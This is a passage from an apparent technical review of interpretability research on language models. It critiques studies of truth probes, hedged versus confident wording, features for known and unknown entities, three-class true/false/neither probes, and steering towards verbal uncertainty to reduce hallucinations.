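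But some changes of form reduce a probe's performance only a little. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format, and the probe scored close to the 0.98 ceiling for that format. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that a truth direction from plain statements worked well in short conversations that ended with the claim, but poorly in longer ones with text after it. Fajardo's prefixes leave the claim at the end, so they should be relatively easy for a probe to handle. A hedge after the claim, as in "Paris is in France, I think", might disrupt a probe more.

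Some of the drop could also come from the cutoff. Fajardo reports accuracy but not AUROC. Suppose the scores for true and false statements have normal distributions with equal spread. At 67% accuracy, the two averages are 0.88 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.73. If a prefix raises every score by two standard deviations and the cutoff stays the same, accuracy falls to 53% because the probe classifies nearly everything as true, but AUROC remains 0.73. Fajardo's results are therefore compatible with a prefix that doesn't change how the probe ranks true and false claims.

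Fajardo also had no neutral filler prefix for comparison. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) shows why one is needed. It tested truth probes on statements that followed other sentences. The probes responded to supporting and contradicting sentences, as they should, but often also to context that should have made no difference.

### Polarity and the 0% prefix

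In the second version of the experiment, Fajardo used 12 prefixes that affirm the claim, such as "I'm convinced that", and 12 that reject it, such as "I highly doubt that". The training label stayed the same after an affirming prefix and flipped after a rejecting one. The label was therefore qt, where t and q are the earlier signs for truth and polarity.

The probe now has to combine the truth of each claim with its prefix. Half the prefixes affirm and half reject, so a probe that identified the truth of every claim perfectly but ignored the prefixes would get only 50% right in training. At layer 16, training accuracy reached 64% to 77% after 20 passes through the data, depending on which topic Fajardo left out. So the probe had learned something about the combination, though some of this could be memorisation, since every claim appeared with all 24 prefixes.

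Fajardo scored the answers against the original truth labels, so a perfect probe that treated "0% certain" as a rejection would score 0% after that prefix and 100% after the others. Accuracy after "0%" was the lowest of the four in every layer. It was 4.2 points lower than after "100%" at layer 16, but only 0.5 to 2.5 points lower in the other layers. Accuracy after "100%" was close to accuracy after "70%" and "90%". If Mistral confused 100% with 0%, accuracy would be low after both.

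Fajardo concludes that the results weakly reject the hypothesis. That seems fair for the 100% prefix, although the probe's training could also explain the result. The training prefixes included confident ones such as "I firmly believe that", with the correct labels, so the probe could have learned that confident wording affirms a claim. Fajardo acknowledges this possibility.

The result for "0%" is harder to interpret. If the probe had recognised it as a rejection as reliably as it recognised the other percentages as affirmations, accuracy would have been about 45%. It was 50.6%. Let a be the probe's accuracy when it interprets the prefix as an affirmation, and r the share of statements for which it does so. If it gives the opposite answer for the rest, its accuracy against the original labels is

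ra + (1 − r)(1 − a).

This is 50% if either r or a is one half, whatever the other value is. A score near chance could therefore mean that the probe interprets "0% certain" inconsistently or that it fails to read whether the claim is true. The phrase is also ambiguous, which makes the score harder to interpret, and it lacks a negative word such as "not", "false" or "doubt", which most of the rejecting prefixes contained.

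A score far below 50% would have been more informative, because it would have meant that the probe still distinguished true from false claims but reversed its answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly argues that if a truth probe trained only on ordinary answers scores below chance when models are instructed to deceive, that doesn't by itself show that the information about truth has disappeared.

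Fajardo also suggests that models may know they are lying when they give a wrong answer after "100%". The experiment doesn't test this, because Mistral only read statements and never completed them. Fajardo didn't check whether Mistral answers questions less accurately after "100%", so the effect may not exist in this model.

### Distances between certain and uncertain wording

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, leave truth aside and measure how far a change in modal wording moves the activations. They built 3,114 pairs of prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token. Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the two members of a pair at each layer ℓ:

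MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(ℓ, certain) − hᵢ(ℓ, uncertain)‖.

Sridhar and colleagues tested three small models. MSU averaged 9.4 across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 11.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 17.0 for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. It rose with depth in all three models, and in Llama it went from about 2.7 at the first layer to 32.0 at the last. The researchers conclude that deeper layers progressively encode linguistic uncertainty.

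The prompts don't support this conclusion well. The abstract describes clinical statements such as "is consistent with" and "may be consistent with", but the sentences come from a collection of persuasive claims released by the AI company Anthropic. One prompt replaces "must" with a blank in the sentence "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy and security" and offers the options "A) Must" and "B) Might". The certain version ends with the answer A and the uncertain version with B. Both versions contain both options, so they differ only in the final letter, which is the token where Sridhar and colleagues recorded the activations.

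In all the examples given, option A is the firmer word. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, MSU can't separate certainty from the letters A and B. Swapping the options in half the pairs would fix this. "Must" also expresses an obligation in this sentence, so replacing it with "might" changes a recommendation into a possibility.

The increase with depth also needs a baseline. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and activations usually become larger in later layers, so the distance between almost any two prompts can grow. Dividing MSU by the distance between unrelated prompts would give a fairer comparison between layers and between models. The higher average for Qwen1.5 may only mean that its activations are larger.

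MSU also does not depend on the direction of each difference. If all 3,114 pairs differed by vectors of length 30 that pointed in unrelated directions, MSU would be 30 even though the pairs had almost no certainty direction in common. The average difference would have a length of only about 30/√3114, or 0.54.

The models probably do have some common direction, because the certain and uncertain prompts formed separate clusters when plotted on the first two principal components. But the letters alone could produce such clusters. In some of the deeper layers, the clusters swapped sides, which Sridhar and colleagues interpret as a reorganisation of meaning. However, they ran principal component analysis separately for each layer, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so clusters can swap sides without any change in the underlying geometry.

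Since the dataset has no truth labels, it can't show whether true and false claims move by different amounts or in different directions when the wording changes. Adding labels would only partly solve the problem. In the earlier notation, and ignoring other variation, confident and hedged wording differ by 2(C + J) for true claims and 2(C − J) for false ones. MSU compares only the lengths of these vectors, and

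‖C + J‖² − ‖C − J‖² = 4C·J.

If the interaction J is perpendicular to C, the lengths are equal no matter how large J is. A truth probe could then fail on hedged text even though MSU is the same for true and false claims.

### Related experiments and a dataset that could fill the gap

Hedging a claim can change what a model does with it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, had five models decide whether to grant access requests from a fictional employee, Alice, whose stored record wrongly listed her as an administrator. When the record stated this without a hedge, every model wrongly granted 81% of all the requests. When it described her as "probably" an administrator, the share fell to between 0% and 40%. These results don't show where inside the models the hedge has its effect.

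A probe trained on correctness may also track something else as a conversation continues. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a linear probe on models' first answers to factual questions, then applied it unchanged as the user asked again, agreed or disagreed, sometimes supplying an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model changed a wrong answer to a correct one, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. Among wrong answers that the model kept when asked again, the score rose for 79 of 80 distinct questions. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in the other four models. Tran varied what the user did rather than how certain a claim sounded, so the result is a reason for caution in interpreting truth probes but doesn't show how they respond to hedges.

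Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing material. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts from PopQA, replaced each correct answer with a false one, and worded each false claim in 19 ways, including "The capital of France is definitely London" and "The capital of France might be London". These two versions both have seven words and end with the same token, which avoids several of the problems with Fajardo's prefixes.

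Du and colleagues used only false claims and measured whether 18 models accepted them in yes-or-no questions. But each record also contains the correct answer, so the same templates could produce true claims. With one template each for the "definitely" and "might" categories, this would give 3,462 × 2 × 2 = 13,848 statements. PopQA covers many obscure entities, so a researcher could also test which facts a model knows and sort the claims by familiarity.

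## Experiments with claims a model cannot know

One way to vary familiarity would be to sort the PopQA claims by what a model knows. Researchers have also used events after the training cutoff, invented entities, and fictional people and places. This choice determines whether a dataset can include both true and false claims at each level of familiarity.

| Source of the claims | Example | Familiar to the model? | Can it be true or false? |
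|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. | No | Yes |
| Invented entities | The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago. | No | No |
| Fictional entities | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Probably | Only within the story |
| Real entities, sorted by the model's answers | The basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. | Depends on the model | Yes |

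There is no city of Staakess, so the claim about it is a neither statement. Like the earlier claims about the pets of Maria's boss, it can't go in a true cell or a false one. A dataset that relies on invented entities for its unfamiliar claims therefore has six groups instead of eight: confident and hedged versions of familiar true claims, familiar false claims and neither statements. Researchers can't use it to separate the effect of truth from its interaction with familiarity.

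Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, probably appears many times in most models' training data. Within the cartoon, it is true that the city is in the Pacific and false that it is in the Atlantic. Pairs of claims like this could test whether a truth direction also tracks truth within a story. They don't fill the missing cells, because they are familiar and have no truth value in the real world.

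Events after the training cutoff and obscure real entities can supply both true and false claims that a model cannot know. But if a model wrongly answers that Barnhorst, an obscure person, was born in Berlin, then the false claim "Barnhorst was born in Berlin" tests a mistaken belief rather than ignorance. Choosing the false birthplace without looking at the model's answers would usually avoid this.

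### Dated news

In 2023, *Does It Know?* introduced Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), a small dataset of timestamped true and falsified facts from several years of news articles. A researcher who knows when a model's training text ends can split the claims at that date. Both halves contain true and false claims, so the split gives four cells. Writing a confident and a hedged version of each claim would give all eight.

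The unfamiliar half of a dataset goes out of date as models are updated. Everything in a dataset from 2023 predates the cutoff of a 2025 model, so a researcher has to collect newer events or study an older model. A recent article can also contain older facts. One from 2024 might mention that Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics, which had been public for years. The familiar half still needs a check like Vicidomini's, which had the model complete each fact, because a minor event from before the cutoff may appear in very little text.

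The paper used TYMES to test a three-way probe called Uncertainty-detecting Contrast-Consistent Search (UCCS). The original Contrast-Consistent Search trains a linear probe without truth labels. It takes an affirmed and a denied version of each claim and adjusts the probe so that the probabilities it assigns to the two versions add up to 1 and lie far from 0.5. The probe therefore has no way to mark a claim about which the model has no information. UCCS adds an "uncertain" class, again without labels. Discarding the claims in that class made true-or-false classification of the remaining claims more accurate across a range of models and tasks.

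That improvement doesn't show that the uncertain class contains unfamiliar claims, because the class is also meant to cover ambiguous ones. TYMES could help distinguish the two kinds of claim, because claims from after the cutoff should fall into the uncertain class more often than equally clear claims from before it.

### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and had two sizes of Gemma 2 complete statements about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

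Lucky guesses can still put an entity in the wrong group. Suppose each entity has four attributes and a model that has learned nothing about it guesses each one correctly 20% of the time. It will get none right 41% of the time, one right 41% of the time, and two or more right 18% of the time. The opposite error can occur when a model has learned a lot about a player but not the attributes tested. Ferrando and colleagues accepted some mislabelling because they needed two clearly different groups rather than a perfect classification.

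To find directions that distinguish the groups, they used *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ.

Here b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction, and most of the weights aⱼ are zero for any given token. The directions, usually called features, often correspond to something recognisable in the text. For each feature, the researchers computed the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so that a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank poorly. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

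The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. They ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had found similar features.

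| Share of titles on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The unknown feature was active much more often, as it should be, but it was inactive on 24% to 47% of the titles. Song titles are a difficult test because a new song's title can be an ordinary phrase or the same as an old song's.

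The features respond to names rather than claims. The training data of a model trained until December 2023 includes a lot of text about Noah Lyles, so the model's feature for known entities would probably be active on his name even in a sentence about the 2024 Olympics. An entity can therefore be familiar to a model when a claim about it is not, and a dataset of recent claims about well-known people would help to separate the two kinds of familiarity.

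#### Steering with the features

Chat models often decline to answer questions about obscure entities. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 such questions while adding each feature's direction to the activations. The model declined almost every time with the unknown feature added, and slightly less often than usual with the known feature added. Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence than the effect of adding it that the model normally uses this direction.

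When asked where Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With moderate steering towards "unknown", it replied that it didn't have access to such information. With stronger steering, it called him Leo Barnhart and described him as a footballer. The steering strengths in the main experiment were about twice the length of the activation vectors, a large change. Steering with ten random features at the same strengths served as a comparison.

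The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown feature increased refusals, but the known feature did not reduce them.

The features also changed how the models retrieved facts. Certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, copy an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown feature to a known name reduced that attention in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 9B, the reduction was significantly larger than for a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, but for the second-best unknown feature it was significantly larger in nine of ten.

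These experiments link familiarity to whether a model answers, but refusing is different from hedging. Another feature may be closer to expressed certainty. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, the researchers excluded refusals and looked for features that were more active just before a wrong answer than before a right one. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

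The writer of that sentence isn't unsure of it. The feature may therefore respond both to talk about unknown things and to the model's own lack of knowledge. A certainty direction computed from natural text could mix the two in the same way, because writers often hedge about things nobody has established.

#### Whether the features track predictable text

Well-known names are also easier to predict token by token, so the features might only measure how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large collection of web pages and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's activation and the token's probability.

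These low correlations are less reassuring than they look, because the features are rarely active. If a feature is active on a share q of tokens, and those tokens are δ standard deviations more predictable than the rest, the correlation is

r = δ√(q(1 − q)).

This treats the feature as either on or off. The known feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067, which gives a δ of about 0.9, so the tokens that activated it were considerably more predictable than average. The unknown feature had a correlation of zero. Predictability can't fully explain the known feature, since most predictable tokens don't activate it, but it could be part of what the feature responds to.

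### True, false and neither

Later work moved from names to whole claims. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs a third class for claims that a model has no basis for accepting or rejecting. They define the classes by the probability of a claim φ given what the model has learned, K, and a threshold ζ above 0.5:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
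- φ is false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below ζ.

On this definition, the claim about Lyles is neither for a model trained until 2023, although it is true in the world.

The researchers built three datasets, with 22,655 statements between them, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each dataset includes negated statements, such as "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia". The 6,252 "neither" statements use invented names, which a program generated based on which short sequences of letters follow one another in real names. From 500 candidate city names, the researchers removed those that appeared in a geographical database and then those for which a Google search found a city with the same or nearly the same spelling, leaving 219. They applied similar checks to countries, medicines and diseases, and checked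 invented words against dictionaries.

#### How the sAwMIL probe works

Most truth probes use only the last token. Sparse Aware Multiple-Instance Learning (sAwMIL) uses every token, treating a statement as a "bag" of activation vectors with a single label. It trains one classifier per class. For the is-true classifier, true statements are positive bags and all others are negative.

Training has three stages:

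1. The classifier learns from whole statements. In a negative bag, every token counts as negative. In a positive bag, at least one token should be positive, but the method doesn't assume which. If one token out of n has the label +1 and the rest have −1, their average is (2 − n)/n, or −0.8 for ten tokens. The method requires the bag's average score to reach this value, with a penalty for falling short.
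2. The classifier scores each token in the positive bags. High-scoring tokens become positive examples if they come from the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative.
3. An ordinary linear classifier, a support vector machine, learns from the relabelled tokens.

The method combines the is-true, is-false and is-neither classifiers into probabilities for the three classes. It then applies *conformal prediction*, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to decide which classes are plausible for a new statement. With the researchers' setting, the plausible classes include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, if the new statements resemble the labelled ones. The probe abstains unless exactly one class is plausible.

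#### Results in 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested whether three ordinary truth probes, trained only on true and false statements, could recognise "neither" statements. A statement counted as "neither" if conformal prediction didn't select exactly one of the two trained labels. The probes often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false. In Llama-3-8B, the difference-in-means probe did this for most of the statements about invented cities.

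The three-class probes did much better. To measure whether sAwMIL transferred between subjects, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Probes trained on cities, medicines and words averaged 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81 on the other two subjects. Excluding statements on which the probes abstained, the averages were 0.82, 0.88 and 0.86. A support vector machine trained on the last token alone was also fairly accurate on the subject it was trained on, but sAwMIL beat it in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

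These results are good evidence that the activations for "neither" statements differ from those for true statements and from those for false ones, and that part of the difference is the same across subjects. They don't establish what the difference is.

The researchers also argue that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, because the cosine between the is-true and is-false directions isn't −1. But each classifier also had to separate its own class from the neither statements, and that alone could make the directions less opposed. Suppose the average activations for the three classes form an equilateral triangle. If we approximate each classifier's direction as the average for its own class minus the average for the other two, the true and false directions point from the triangle's centre towards two of its corners. They are 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is −0.5, even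 though the averages for true and false statements differ only along one side of the triangle.

For sAwMIL, the two directions had an average effective rank of 1.93, so they spanned almost two full dimensions. Under the usual entropy-based definition, two directions of equal length with a cosine of −0.5 also have an effective rank of 1.93. The geometry is therefore consistent with a single true–false line plus something that distinguishes "neither" statements from both true and false ones. That could be missing knowledge or just the strange names.

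The researchers used steering to test whether the is-true direction has a causal effect on a model's output. They shifted the activations at the end of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of random tokens. The gap was 0.44 residual standard deviations for sAwMIL and 0.16 for difference in means. Because the comparison was with random tokens rather than a wrong country, the effect may partly reflect a preference for any plausible ending. They didn't steer along the is-neither direction, so the test doesn't show whether models use that signal.

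### Treating neither statements as true

Fictional entities let researchers compare familiar and unfamiliar statements labelled neither true nor false ("neither" statements). In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added fictional cities, medicines and words to the three datasets. They tested how treating "neither" statements as true affected the classification of real facts in 21 models.

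One version of the experiment changed only the probe's training labels. The original sAwMIL probe learned to separate true statements from everything else. The new probe learned from the same statements, but with one group that was neither true nor false relabeled as true. The *retraction rate* is the share of true test statements accepted by the original probe that the new probe rejects. If the original probe accepts 600 true statements and the new one rejects 12 of them, the rate is 0.02.

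Rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words. Invented names often caused at least as many retractions as fictional ones, but the order varied between datasets and the differences were small. The number of relabelled statements also varied. The cities dataset has 700 fictional statements and 1,752 statements with invented names modelled on real ones, so the second group could have moved the probe further because it was larger.

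Relabelling also leaves the model and its activations unchanged, so the small rates are little evidence of whether the model would change its answers. They show that a linear probe can group "neither" statements with true ones without misclassifying many of the true ones.

In the other version, which tested the models' answers directly, Dies and colleagues put 100 "neither" statements into the prompt before asking whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The table gives median retraction rates across the models.

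| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names modelled on real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names modelled on fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional names | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional names, only claims true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

These shifts are large, and the number of statements was the same in each condition, so the comparison is fairer than the one based on relabelling. The invented names clearly disrupted the models' answers more. But a retraction could mean that the model's answer changed to "false" or to "neither". After reading 100 sentences like "Dostab is a scencer", a model may treat the next sentence as more nonsense, without any change in how it represents the fact. Separate rates for "false" and "neither" would help distinguish these possibilities.

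The study also checked the order of familiarity, using the probability that models assigned to the last word or phrase of each statement. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false ones, fictional ones and those with invented names. This ranking supports the contrast between fictional statements and those with invented names. It also shows that text probability is a poor measure of familiarity for a crossed dataset, since sorting claims by it would put more true claims than false ones in the familiar cells.

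#### A graded measure

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) proposed a measure that doesn't involve relabelling. It estimates how well a belief holds up when the model considers it alongside other claims. The study used 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It also used the original datasets, in which all the "neither" statements have invented names, so it doesn't compare invented names with names from fiction.

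A sAwMIL probe first sorts the statements into true, false and neither. The true ones count as the model's beliefs. For each belief P, the researchers take every other statement x that the probe didn't classify as false, write "Given x, P", and estimate the probability of P from the activations. The stability of the belief is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which P stays above t) / (number of statements x).

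The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classified as true. With three classes, t can be as low as about one third, so a belief can count as stable even when its probability is below one half.

The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The probability of a belief alone explained 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject, so stability measures more than individual probability.

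To test whether the measure predicts behaviour, the researchers matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model about each one and then challenged its answer three times. The less stable beliefs showed larger average changes in probability in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences were small, at 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24.

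The published averages can't show how familiarity affects stability, because the statements x mix real facts with invented names. If the probe classified everything correctly, invented names would make up 39% of these statements for cities, 25% for medicines and 59% for words. The study acknowledges that this mix affects γ. Calculating γ separately for real facts and invented names would test whether unfamiliar claims weaken beliefs more.

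### Strange names

Invented names differ from real ones in more than familiarity. A model's tokenizer will probably keep "Paris" whole and split "Staakess" into several rarely used pieces. An invented name may also look like a spelling mistake. Ferrando's unknown feature was active on "Michael Joordan", one letter away from a very familiar name. For medicines, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed real names that didn't appear in common collections of text, which made the remaining real names differ even more from the invented ones.

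Transfer between subjects doesn't solve this problem, because the same kind of program generated the invented cities, medicines and words, and a probe could detect that program's style in all three. Dies and colleagues created one set of invented names with letter pairs similar to those in real names, and another with letter pairs similar to those in fictional names. This makes simple spelling cues a less likely explanation, but the names can still differ in their tokens, length and overall plausibility.

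Claims about events after the cutoff would be a stronger test, because they can use ordinary names. A researcher could train the is-neither classifier on invented cities and apply it to the claims about Lyles and Thompson. It should classify both claims as neither if it detects missing knowledge, but not if it detects strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that future work use events held out by date.

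Training a copy of the model on a made-up atlas that includes Staakess would create the opposite case, a strange name that the model knows. An is-neither classifier that responds to missing knowledge should then stop activating on claims the atlas covers, while one that responds to spelling should stay active.

### Hidden knowledge

Researchers can't prove that a claim is missing from a model's training data. Companies rarely publish all of that data, and a search engine covers the current web rather than the text a model was trained on. Publishing a dataset of unfamiliar claims can also make those claims familiar to later models. The invented names, such as Staakess, are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, so newer models may have been trained on them.

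Researchers can at least test whether a model knows about events after its cutoff. If it gives the true version of a claim a higher probability than the false version about half the time, it has no obvious advantage over guessing. With 200 pairs, a model that guesses would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. A higher score could mean that some results leaked into the training data or that the true claims were easier to guess, as when a favourite wins a race.

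Passing this test doesn't rule out a small leak. A model that knew 5% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 52.5% accuracy, and 200 pairs are too few to distinguish that reliably from chance. The test can't be used for invented entities because neither version is correct.

### Unfamiliar claims that score as false

A probe with only two classes, true and false, must assign an unfamiliar claim to one of them. If the familiarity and truth directions overlap, it will often classify the claim as false. Suppose the truth direction T and the familiarity direction F have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, with no interaction for familiar claims. On a probe that points along T, familiar true claims score 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and familiar false ones score −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so the cutoff halfway between them is 0.3. If the model has no information about an unfamiliar claim, truth contributes nothing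 and the claim scores −0.3, which is below the cutoff, so the probe classifies it as false.

A probe that labels every unfamiliar claim false would be 50% accurate on a balanced set of such claims, the same as random guessing. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the true and false cells, since this probe would score 100% on false claims and 0% on true ones.

The existing results don't show that unfamiliar claims always score as false, since the binary probes classified some "neither" statements as true and others as false. A person who knows that there is no city called Staakess could also reasonably call the claim about its location false and the negated version true. The datasets contain both versions, so comparing their scores can test whether a probe rejects claims about invented cities for this reason. If it does, it should accept the negated claims. If it rejects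 both versions, something else is lowering the score, such as the unfamiliar names.

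## Comparing the direction for stated confidence with the direction for accuracy

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose how certain each statement sounded. A model also expresses confidence in its own answers, by hedging, declining to answer or giving a numerical confidence rating. Several studies have computed a direction from these expressions and compared it with some measure of what the model knows. If the two are separate, a model could have good information about its own accuracy and still word its answers too firmly.

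### A direction from hedged and firm answers

Ji and colleagues used trivia questions and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found their direction in four steps:

1. They asked the model to answer each question in one sentence, hedging if it was uncertain, and sampled several answers.
2. Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer for decisiveness from 0 to 1. One minus the average score is the question's verbal uncertainty.
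3. They kept the questions at the two extremes. In the main experiments, the "certain" group had scores of at most 0.05 and the "uncertain" group had scores of at least 0.9.
4. At each layer, they took the difference in means between the two groups, using the activations at the last token of the question.

At that token, the model hasn't started its answer, so the direction must reflect something that predicts how the model will answer, rather than hedging words in the answer itself.

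The two groups formed separate clusters from the middle layers onwards. In those layers, directions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA were also similar, as were directions based on the scores of two other judges. The researchers also scored answers by their similarity to two lists of stock phrases. One list expressed the speaker's ignorance, as in "I simply don't know", and the other mostly expressed that nobody knows the answer, as in "Nobody knows". Both gave much the same direction as the judge. This suggests the direction isn't specific to one judge, but the method can't distinguish a model's own doubt from a report that a question is unsettled. Trivia questions have known answers, so both lists probably matched the same refusals.

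### Different questions in the two groups

Refusals probably make up most of the uncertain group. The sample scores in the judge's instructions correspond to an uncertainty of 0.2 for an answer with "I think", 0.4 for one that begins "I'm not really sure about this" and 1 for "I don't know". If every hedged answer scored 0.4, at least 83% of a question's samples would have to be refusals for the average to reach 0.9. Ji and colleagues note that answers expressing uncertainty without refusing were rare before steering.

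The direction therefore mainly compares questions the model declined with different questions it answered firmly. Suppose 90% of the firmly answered questions concern familiar facts, compared with 10% of the declined ones. In the earlier notation, and ignoring truth, the difference in means is 2C + 1.6F. If C and F are perpendicular and have length 1, this difference has a cosine of 0.78 with the certainty direction, and its remaining component lies along the familiarity direction.

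The researchers also combined the three datasets for the main experiments, which adds another imbalance. The model consistently declined 31.0% of PopQA questions, 3.2% of NQ-Open questions and 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. With equal numbers of questions from each, PopQA would supply 87% of the consistent refusals but only about 20% of the questions the model answered. The style of PopQA questions can't explain the whole direction, because a direction from TriviaQA alone worked almost as well on PopQA. Familiarity could still explain it, because each dataset contains both well-known and obscure facts.

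The effects of steering suggest that the direction covers more than refusal. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, a model correctly named the Harlem River. Under weak steering towards uncertainty, it said it was uncertain but gave the same answer, and under strong steering it declined to answer. This is a single example, and a vector that made the question seem unfamiliar might have the same effect. Ferrando and colleagues' feature for unknown entities also increased refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing that feature with this direction would be informative.

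### Using verbal uncertainty to detect errors

Ji and colleagues compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, their measure of internal confidence. On PopQA, the correlation between the two was close to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.08 in Qwen and 0.15 in Mistral, but 0.59 in Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model declined only 14.0% of the questions, about a third of the 8B model's share, which fits the earlier explanation that consistent refusals weaken the correlation.

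If verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy carry different information, the two together should predict errors better than either alone. The researchers trained a logistic regression to detect hallucinations, which they defined as wrong answers that aren't refusals. The table gives AUROC for semantic entropy alone, then for both measures together.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
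|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.792 → 0.797 | 0.715 → 0.730 | 0.722 → 0.747 |
| NQ-Open | 0.653 → 0.660 | 0.645 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.624 |
| PopQA | 0.712 → 0.757 | 0.660 → 0.738 | 0.534 → 0.754 |

Adding verbal uncertainty improved hallucination detection in all nine comparisons. But refusals don't count as hallucinations, so a measure that detects refusals will help even if it can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In every model, both the improvement and the refusal rate were smallest on TriviaQA and largest on PopQA. For Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone scored 0.757, slightly better than the two measures combined. Repeating the analysis without refusals would show how much hedging itself adds.

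### Steering towards semantic entropy

The researchers then made the model sound less certain when it had high semantic entropy but little verbal uncertainty. For an answer that the detector flagged, they added the direction to the activations with strength

α = clip(s − v, 0, α_max).

Here v is verbal uncertainty, s is semantic entropy divided by its maximum, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a limit chosen for each model. With ten samples and an entropy of 1.83, s is 1.83/2.30, or about 0.79. If v is 0.05, the strength is 0.74.

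The table gives averages over the three datasets, in per cent. Before steering, the researchers treated all wrong answers as confident.

| Model | Confident and wrong | Hedged and wrong, after | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
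| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident hallucinations fell by an average of 29.6% relative to their original rate. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the reduction came from fewer wrong answers overall, mostly because the models declined more questions. In the other two models, more than half of the reduction came from hedging.

Adding random vectors of the same size to Llama 3.1 8B also reduced confident hallucinations. They had 74% of the direction's effect on TriviaQA, 36% on NQ-Open and 40% on PopQA. The direction clearly had an effect beyond that of random vectors on the two harder datasets, but most of its small effect on TriviaQA could come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

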